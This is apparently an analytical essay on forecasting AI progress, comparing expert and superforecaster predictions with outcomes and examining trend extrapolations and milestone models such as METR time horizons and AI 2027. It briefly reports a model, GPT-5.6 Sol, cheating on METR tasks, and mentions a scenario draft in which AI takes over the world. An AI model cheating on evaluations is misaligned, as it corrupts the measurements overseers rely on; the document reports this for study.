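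This was a jump in the published scores, but the benchmark was little more than a year old and few teams had seriously attempted it, so there was no earlier rate of progress to compare it with. Much of the improvement in the underlying models had happened before anyone applied them to the task.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the summer and autumn of 2022, put superforecasters and subject specialists in teams and encouraged them to change one another's minds. Its main subject was the risk of human extinction by 2100, but it also had questions about AI progress that have since come due. In 2025 the institute reported the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened:

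| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score at least as high as the actual one | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score at least as high as the actual one | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were much too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. Multiplying the three probabilities would greatly exaggerate how unlikely the outcome was, because better language models raised all three results. Anyone who underestimated those models was likely to be wrong on all three. The misses are in effect one large error, which is less damning than three independent ones, but it also means that adding more questions of this kind would not have given forecasters a more balanced record.

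Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed these contests and the AI Impacts survey in *Language models surprised us* (2023). She concluded that most experts had underestimated progress in 2022 and 2023, and urged them to write down what they expected over the next two years so that any further surprises would be on record.

### The forecasts of 2025, scored in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who regularly answer new questions about AI. Its experts often disagree widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the institute asked the panel in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter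 put it at 30% or less.

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts by several groups, including his own, with 18 months of progress. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Someone who expected what the company heads promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

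| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panellists) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
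| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These misses aren't directly comparable, but most can be converted into time. The task-length forecast was about eight months late. Todd had expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, so the 94% reached in September 2026 was more than three years ahead of his forecast. He had been more bullish than most of the panel. Only his revenue forecast, he thinks, may prove too optimistic. His median for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, though he still expects the result to fall within his stated range. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he counts that as correct.

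Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI taking over AI research extremely rapidly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and with more data they raised that to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a year of events in the scenario takes 16 months. Its numbers were still closer than those of most panels, although many readers had considered it wildly exaggerated. Its revenue forecast was even too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

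The superforecasters' poor showing is less surprising because they earned the title on short-range geopolitical questions, where the safest answer was often that little would change. Predicting little change leads to large errors when the quantity being forecast doubles several times before the closing date.

### Jumps or an underrated trend

In the terms used here, Todd's explanation of his errors is that he underrated a change of pace that had already begun, not that he missed a jump. He writes that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often settled on a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. If a quantity used to double every eight months and has recently doubled every four, the old trend gives an almost fivefold increase over 18 months and the new one a 23-fold increase. A compromise of doubling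 every six months gives an eightfold increase, only about a third of what happens if the new pace continues.

His second error was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as comparable to one from 10% to 12%. Scores multiply near the bottom of an S-curve, so the right comparison was a rise from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath shows how much this matters. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. At the end of 2025 the figure was 40%. A straight line through those two scores reaches about 65% in September 2026. For an S-curve, the natural scale is the logarithm of the odds:

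log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of problems solved. On this scale the score rose from −3.9 to −0.4 in about 14 months. Another nine months at the same rate bring it to roughly 1.9, which is 87%. The actual score was 94%. Most of what looks like an extraordinary leap in 2026 is therefore a continuation of the pace of 2025. It is easy to choose the right curve afterwards, of course, and two scores are a thin basis for any trend. In August 2025, when Todd made his forecast, the record covered only nine months.

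This explanation doesn't account for the largest miss. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, some 28 years earlier, AI seems to have solved the prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to have predicted it. Todd also notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

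The score on an unsolved problem stays at zero until someone solves it, so researchers had no trend to extrapolate and had to judge how much harder the problem was than those AI could already solve. Todd expected a wide gap between finding known answers and having new ideas. Forecasters could have seen from FrontierMath scores that something was coming, but nobody knew what score, if any, would correspond to solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

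## Running trends forward

Most measures of language technology have some past record, and the simplest forecast is to extend it. The argument for doing so, even if progress comes in jumps, is that a long record already includes the average contribution of past breakthroughs, so a forecaster does not need to know what the next method will be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that separate trends, such as those in computing power and benchmark scores, can be used to check one another.

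This works only if the measure changes regularly and keeps its meaning as systems improve.

### Speech recognition on a human scale

In *Speech and language processing*, Church (2003) asked whether the past could predict the future. His model of a good trend was Moore's law, under which computer performance doubles and prices halve about every 18 months, and he noted similar arguments for consistent progress in speech over decades. But he also warned of "major dislocations" that overturn the assumptions behind a trend. For example, once anyone could afford to store petabytes (millions of gigabytes), people would have so much text and speech that searching it would matter more than dictating it. The trend in dictation accuracy could then continue but be a poor guide to the field.

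Roger Moore, who ran the surveys of speech researchers, describes in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology* how he extrapolated the performance of speech recognisers using the Human Equivalent Noise Ratio. This measures how much noise it would take for a person to make as many errors as the machine. A raw error rate depends on both the machine's ability and the difficulty of the recording. The ratio largely removes the effect of difficulty, because a difficult recording is difficult for people too. The trend also has a natural end point, where the machine performs as well as a person listening without added noise.

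Moore's timeline of the field shows how unstable a growth rate can be. In November 2013 the analyst firm TechNavio forecast that the global voice recognition market would grow by 22% a year from 2012 to 2016. Fourteen months later it forecast 9.4% a year from 2015 to 2019. Over ten years, the first rate would multiply the market by 7.3 and the second by 2.5.

### From prediction error to human level

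Matthew Barnett's *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021) extends the trend in how well language models predict text. If a model gave probability p to the character that came next, its error on that character is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p was 1/2, 2 bits if p was 1/4, and 0 if p was 1. The average error over a long text is the cross-entropy. No model's cross-entropy can be lower than the entropy of the language, which is the uncertainty that would remain even with the best possible predictions. In the early 1950s the mathematician Claude Shannon tested how well people could guess the next character of English text, and estimated the entropy to be between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

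Barnett used 0.6 bits per character as his main threshold for a human-level model. GPT-3 was already fairly close. Its perplexity on a standard collection of text was 20.5, which means its prediction of each word was as uncertain as a choice among 20.5 equally likely words. At 5.6 characters a word, that is log₂(20.5)/5.6, or 0.78 bits per character.

Barnett took record scores from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. He kept only benchmarks with at least five papers and at least one result from 2020 or later. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the records over time and calculated when it would reach 0.6. The median date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024, but one benchmark gave 2034. He also fitted lines to the standing record at 14-day intervals, which gives more weight to records that lasted. In 2017, Shen and colleagues made a similar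 extrapolation and arrived at 2027 to 2037.

Barnett listed many doubts. The website relied on its users to submit results, some systems had used extra training data, and he had not measured the entropy of each collection of text. The trend might also not follow a straight line. He said the result was not his considered view and he might have made a mistake. Still, changing the threshold to anything between 0.4 and 0.8 moved the dates by a few years at most. He concluded that either the trends would soon break down or human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two.

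If "human level" means that people often can't tell the model from a person in a short conversation, the mean date was very accurate, because language models passed such tests in experiments released in 2025. It is much harder to say whether any model has reached 0.6 bits, because developers now rarely publish scores on these old benchmarks, and they tune chatbots to be useful rather than to predict text. The models may also have seen the test texts during training.

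Barnett pointed out that a model that reached his threshold, the entropy of English, would technically be superhuman, since people are not particularly good at guessing the next character. In *Where is human level on text prediction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, participants disagreed about where human performance lies. One argument was that predicting text as well as people do requires logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world. GPT-3 plainly lacked these at a human level, so if it already predicted text as well as people, something was wrong with the idea that models gain such abilities by learning to predict text. Barnett's date was therefore about right for reaching the threshold, but nobody had established how that threshold related to human ability.

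### What a falling error leaves out

Prediction error is averaged over all kinds of text, and any particular ability affects only a small share of it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a new model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, up from 10% in the previous model. The error on those tokens falls from 3.32 bits to 0.15, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0003 bits. A slight improvement in predicting punctuation could hide a change that small. A forecaster could therefore predict the average exactly and still not foresee that the model would learn arithmetic.

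Averages of many abilities are easier to predict than single abilities. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), published by Epoch AI, compares models of 36 sizes whose training compute differed by up to five orders of magnitude. Overall performance on BIG-bench and MMLU rose fairly smoothly with scale, consistent with an S-curve. But a company planning a product usually needs a forecast for one task, and performance on a single task can stay at the level of guessing for a long time, as the thresholds described earlier show.

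*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) tried to connect a model's error to how much text a trained expert would need to tell the model's behaviour from a person's. In a simple version of the reasoning, a model's error is 0.01 bits per token above the minimum, so each token gives the expert about 0.01 bits of evidence. Being 95% sure requires odds of 19 to 1, or 4.25 bits, so the expert needs about 425 tokens. If the excess error falls to 0.0001 bits per token, the expert needs about 42,500 tokens, the length of a short novel. This method can give only an upper bound on the compute required to automate a job, because a machine may do the job well without imitating a person so closely.

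### Seconds per word in translation

In *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* (2022), the company Translated measures the work machine translation leaves for people by "time to edit", the number of seconds per word a professional translator spends checking and correcting a machine-translated passage. The data cover more than two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. According to The Next Web (2023), the average fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023, and would reach 1 second in about five years. Translated treats one second as the point where checking a machine's translation takes no longer than checking a colleague's, and calls this the singularity in translation. In its press release, *The speed of progress towards singularity in AI*, Translated put this "about six years" away, so both estimates point to around 2028.

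The projected date for reaching one second depends on the curve used. A straight line from 3.5 seconds in mid-2015 to 2 seconds at the start of 2023 falls by 0.2 seconds a year and reaches one second in 2028. If the time falls by the same percentage each year, it reaches one second in 2032. If only the excess over one second shrinks by a constant percentage, the average is still 1.4 seconds in 2030 and never reaches one. Translated describes its full series as surprisingly linear, which favours 2028. But the decline must slow at some point, because the straight line would reach zero in 2033 and translators need some time to check text.

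During these years translators moved from Google's statistical system to its neural one, and then to Translated's own ModernMT. Translated expected editing time to drop suddenly with each new type of system, but the trend line was smooth. This supports the claim that breakthroughs are already part of the trend. However, Translated suspects the line was smooth because translators switched at different times. If so, it reflects gradual adoption, and the systems themselves may still have improved in steps.

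Translated also excluded sentences that needed no edits or took more than 10 seconds a word to edit. As systems improve, the first group presumably grows and the second shrinks, so the published trend may understate progress. The figures are the company's own, describe a service it sells, and cover only six major target languages. At the time, raw machine output still had about 50 errors per thousand words, compared with about 10 after review by a top translator. Translated does not seem to have published a later value, so outsiders can't check whether the trend stayed linear after language models overtook older translation systems in 2023.

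### Compute, money, data and power

A forecaster can start with what goes into making systems instead of what they can do. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, examines how fast each input has been growing and why, and assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious obstacle.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times |
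| Revenue of leading AI developers | 3 times |
| Size of training datasets | 2.7 times |
| Installed capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3 times |
| Power for the most advanced AI | 2.1 times |

If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow about a thousandfold in five years. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to need that much more compute than those of 2025, on hardware costing hundreds of billions of dollars and drawing gigawatts of power. It found no single compelling reason why this could not happen. High-quality human text may run short, but developers can also use images, sound and model-generated text. The most credible causes it found for a departure from the trend were changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or power, and the automation of AI research.

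The same figures show why the projection stops at 2030. A single leading training run used about 2.5% of installed chip capacity. If runs grow 4.5 times a year and capacity 2.3 times, that share almost doubles every year, and after about five and a half years one run would need every leading AI chip in the world. Longer runs or faster chip production would postpone this, but training compute cannot keep growing at the present rate for ten years unless chip supply grows much faster.

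To get from compute to abilities, Epoch AI extends only the benchmark scores that have already begun to rise, and it presents the result as a minimum. It listed "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task with little sign of progress. Todd recounts that about a year later, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow. Epoch AI had said that such breakthroughs are inherently hard to predict, so the miss does not contradict its method, but its trend lines left out one of the most important developments of the following year.

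### The length of tasks that models can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units of human working time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success, p, on tasks that take people a time t:

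ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

The model's time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, or 2^(a/b). It describes task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

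METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated how long the horizon takes to double:

| Period | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row of the last column reuses the old estimates for the earliest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026, including these:

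| Model | 50% success | 95% interval | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 3.1 hours |

The intervals are wide because the test had few tasks long enough to measure these models well. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, METR had proper human timings for only five. Cheating added to the uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If horizons double every four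 months, that gap represents about a year and a half of progress.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), used much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and found none useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

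### A faster pace since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a change of pace by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a single straight line predicted poorly. The best fit was two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models began with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This fit includes both a jump and a change of pace, but several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well.

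The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no change. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers have not focused on in recent training. But the data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

Researchers disagree about the cause. The reasoning models arrived together with more computing power per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a post on LessWrong, attributes the faster pace to rapid growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning. Developers could increase this compute quickly while it was a small share of their spending. The post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large. The November figure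 of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

Large increases in reinforcement learning did not produce the leap that some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought there were fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They did not, and he saw no very large jumps that year. He estimated that the horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer record.

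Part of the acceleration may come from how it is measured. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached an hour in early 2025. That could explain some of the fast growth in 2024, but not the growth from one hour to more than twelve since then.

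The growth rate is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but if horizons double every four months, this would move a forecast date by only about five months.

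### One hour of work, extended for ten years

Suppose a model can now finish tasks that take a person one hour. The table shows how many hours of human work its tasks would represent if that length doubled every seven months, as in METR's record from 2019 to 2025, or every four months, as it has more recently. In the last column, growth starts at the faster rate but follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

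| Years ahead | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | S-curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 64 | 60 |
| 3 | 35 | 512 | 339 |
| 5 | 380 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 10 | 145,000 | 1.07 billion | 1,000 |

After two years, the first two forecasts are a little over one working day and eight working days, and a company could plan for both. After five years, they are about two months and 16 years, taking 2,000 hours as a working year. After ten years, they are 72 years and more than half a million years, too long for any task a person could be timed doing. The level forecast stops being informative somewhere between two and five years out.

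Forecasts of dates depend less on which trend is used. The model would reach tasks of one working year after 6.4 years on the slower trend and 3.7 years on the faster one, a gap of less than three years. The slower trend takes 1.75 times as long to reach any task length. Both dates assume that growth stays exponential. If growth follows the S-curve instead, the model never reaches tasks of one working year.

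Nobody could have chosen between the last two columns from two years of data, because the values are 64 and 60 hours and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone runs from 5 to 61 hours. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes this case with METR's actual data. It finds that an S-curve also fits, with the fast progress since September 2024 as its steep middle part. It concludes that data alone cannot rule out either shape, and that continued exponential growth is also plausible. METR replies that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and that an S-curve fitted only to its rising part can have almost any ceiling. Both of METR's points are right, but the second is also a reason for caution about ten-year forecasts, because a ceiling may exist even if no one can estimate it. The growth reported in 2026 counts against a very low ceiling.

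Slower growth in compute would slow the growth in task length without stopping it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in task length and more compute for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving as before, a doubling time of 4 months would lengthen to almost 9. Epoch AI suspects that researchers need growing compute to find better algorithms, so the slowdown could be greater.

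The length of the record also matters. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, error in the estimated trend contributes more to forecast error than future fluctuations do once the forecast covers a longer period than the record. METR's whole record goes back about seven years, and the faster trend less than three, so a ten-year forecast is longer than either.

### When the unit stops making sense

Over one year, extrapolation has worked reasonably well when the forecaster chose the right slope. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes the forecast she made in January, when the longest horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, which she raised to 24 in case the faster pace continued. Within weeks a model had reached 12 hours, and in March she guessed more than 100. If the horizon had doubled every four months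 from Claude Opus 4.5, it would have reached about 47 hours by the end of the year. That is close to the working week that METR reported in November, although the tasks had changed by then.

Cotra doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of one failed test, but a team can divide a month-long project, and longer projects are often collections of shorter tasks. Once a model reaches a horizon of a few weeks, it may be able to work on projects of almost any size, provided it can do each part and keep good records. It may also fail because somebody still has to understand the whole project. Either way, the difference between a one-year task and a ten-year task may mean little. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement,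 so exponential growth on a chosen measure doesn't necessarily mean exponential growth in ability.

Tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking are also unlike most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A constant ratio of 33 would matter little for a ten-year forecast, because it amounts to a delay of five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Four months is a very short record, but if the difference lasts, forecasts of ordinary work will need a separate trend line with its own doubling time.

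## Models that step from milestone to milestone

Unlike a trend line, which follows a single rule of growth, a step model lets the pace change at each milestone. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how much work each stage between milestones needs and how much faster the work goes afterwards. Most of the recent step models are about AI that does AI research, because faster research would make every later milestone arrive sooner.

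### Three stages of three years

Suppose three milestones lie ahead and each needs three years of work at today's pace. At a constant pace, researchers reach the third after nine years. If the pace doubles after each milestone, they need

3 + 3/2 + 3/4 = 5.25 years

A delay in the first stage delays the final milestone by the same amount. If the first stage takes six years instead of three, the third milestone comes after 8.25 years. Three extra years of work would add only 1.5 years in the second stage and nine months in the third, because researchers would be working faster by then.

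The table gives the years needed to reach the third milestone. Each milestone multiplies the pace by the number at the top of the column.

| Time to first milestone | No speed-up | 1.5 times | 2 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 7.50 | 4.83 | 3.75 | 2.22 |
| 3 years | 9.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| 6 years | 12.00 | 9.33 | 8.25 | 6.72 |

Whether there is any speed-up matters a great deal, but its exact size matters less. A twofold speed-up saves 3.75 years, and raising it to fivefold saves only another year and a half. Even with an infinite speed-up, the third milestone could not arrive before the first.

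The first stage also contributes most of the uncertainty. If the work in each stage has a standard deviation of two years, and the stages are independent, the total time has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1² + 0.5²), or 2.3 years. The first stage accounts for 76% of the variance, so a forecaster with limited time should spend most of it on the first milestone.

A forecast of total progress over ten years is much less stable. After the third milestone, the pace is eight times today's. If researchers reach it in 5.25 years, they will make another 38 years' worth of progress before year ten. If the first milestone slips by three years, they will make only 14 years' worth.

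The example also assumes that each stage takes the same amount of work. If each takes twice as much as the one before (3, 6 and 12 years at the initial pace), doubling the pace at every milestone only keeps the milestones three years apart, for a total of 9 years.

### "What 2026 looks like"

In August 2021, the month in which Hannun predicted that voice assistants would improve only incrementally, Daniel Kokotajlo published a story about the next five years of language models. As Kokotajlo (2021) explains in *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote a history of 2022, treated it as given, wrote a history of 2023, and so on. The steps are years instead of milestones, but each depends on the last in the same way. Such a story is almost certain to go wrong somewhere. If each of the five years had a 70% chance of being right given the years before, the whole would have a 17% chance. It is therefore fairer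 to score the claims one by one:

| Year in the story | Claim | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies tune large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right |
| 2023 | Excitement becomes extreme and venture capital pours in | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | About right for 2024, but developers soon went well beyond it |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
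| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | Right, but the controls began in 2022 |
| 2025 | AI matches human experts at *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation | Right, but it happened in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers get better answers by letting models run for longer | Right, from late 2024 |
| 2026 | Assistants do serious paid work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right |
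| 2026 | AI has not sped up world economic growth | Right so far |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda transforms politics, and the internet splits into rival territories | Mostly wrong |

The claim about running models for longer is the most impressive, because it describes reasoning models three years before they appeared. Kokotajlo also expected developers to turn pretrained transformers into agents through reinforcement learning. He thought the training would use games, but developers mostly used mathematics and programming problems. This may be why the story underestimates what AI could do by the end. In its version of 2025, AI systems almost never have a useful research idea, and in its version of 2026 they do nothing comparable to solving famous open problems in mathematics.

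*Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions, including his predictions about propaganda. The praise is too generous, but Kokotajlo's story was far better than most forecasts of its time. He had challenged critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story from 2021. The challenge is fair, but there were so few rival stories that nobody knows how many would have failed.

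The story's accuracy up to 2026 is little evidence for what Kokotajlo thought would come next. In a later comment he said that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over the world. He worried that readers who expected powerful AI to be decades away had found the story plausible without noticing that it was leading to a takeover. But a reader could consistently accept the chatbots and assistants while doubting the takeover, which depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research.

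### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the later scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, is about that step. Its first major milestone is the superhuman coder. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), this is a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. A companion forecast gave each milestone a speed-up and estimated how long people working without AI would need to get from one to the next:

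| Milestone | Speed of algorithmic progress | Human work to the next milestone | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | about 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | about 19 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | about 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | | December 2027 |

These numbers are judgements, since nobody could measure the effect of systems that did not exist. They allow for bottlenecks. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. That is about 900 times the coding capacity, but the estimated rate of progress is only five times as high.

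At a speed-up of five, four years of work take almost ten months. In the scenario they take five months, because the speed-up rises toward 25 along the way. In total, nearly 120 years of human work fit into nine months. As in the example with three stages, the date of the first milestone therefore almost entirely determines the date of the last. If the superhuman coder arrives three years late, the later milestones do too.

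AI 2027 uses two methods to forecast when the superhuman coder will arrive. The first extends METR's trend in task length. The second starts from the date when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases. The second method gives a median of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for another forecaster and 2032 for an outside group. After adjusting for factors outside the models, the forecasters settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033.

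The scenario's date was earlier than all three adjusted medians. The AI 2027 team defended 2027 as one of the most likely single years, which is compatible with a later median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that a detailed scenario gives up some probability in exchange for specific hypotheses.

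### Disputes over the curve

Critics concentrated on the shape of the curve for task length. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, infinitely many take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

With D at four months, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in 40 months, whatever length it starts from. The choice of target hardly matters either. Starting at one hour, the curve reaches tasks of one working year after 27 months and tasks of a thousand working years after 36. With ordinary exponential growth, it would take 44 and 84 months. Much of the forecast therefore came from the assumed curve, which the data were too few to confirm.

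The argument for such a curve was that an AI that can do a ten-year project can probably do a twenty-year one, so the last doublings in task length should be easy. Some critics replied that this is a result of measuring ability by task length. If long tasks are easier than their length suggests, the curve will bend upward, but that is no reason to expect the underlying abilities any sooner.

Another objection concerned the gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. A task with clear instructions and a few hundred lines of code is very different from the work of an AI company, and the outside group forecast a later date partly for this reason. The modelers replied that their superhuman coder had to handle messy, open-ended engineering, and that they had added time for these gaps.

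In May 2025 they also moved the second method's median from 2028 to 2030, with a range from 2026 to 2095, and published an analysis of how much the curve's shape mattered. Around the end of the year, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced the model with a new one. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

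AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. A shift of about a year and a half in three months is large for an event two to four years away. But these forecasters have revised their dates in both directions, while the speech researchers postponed theirs in survey after survey.

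### Extrapolating the speed-up itself

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project conceded much of the criticism. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does, and disagreement about the curve can produce vastly different dates. The team now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Let U₀ be that speed-up today, U₁ the speed-up at which the milestone arrives, and D the time in which U − 1 doubles. Then

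months to the milestone = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

The 1 is the engineer's speed without AI, so U − 1 is the speed that AI adds. The first row of the table uses Kokotajlo's median estimates, and each of the other rows changes one estimate.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Speed-up at the milestone | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 20 times | 21 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | 20 times | 33 |
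| 2 times | 3.5 months | 20 times | 15 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 32 times | 25 |

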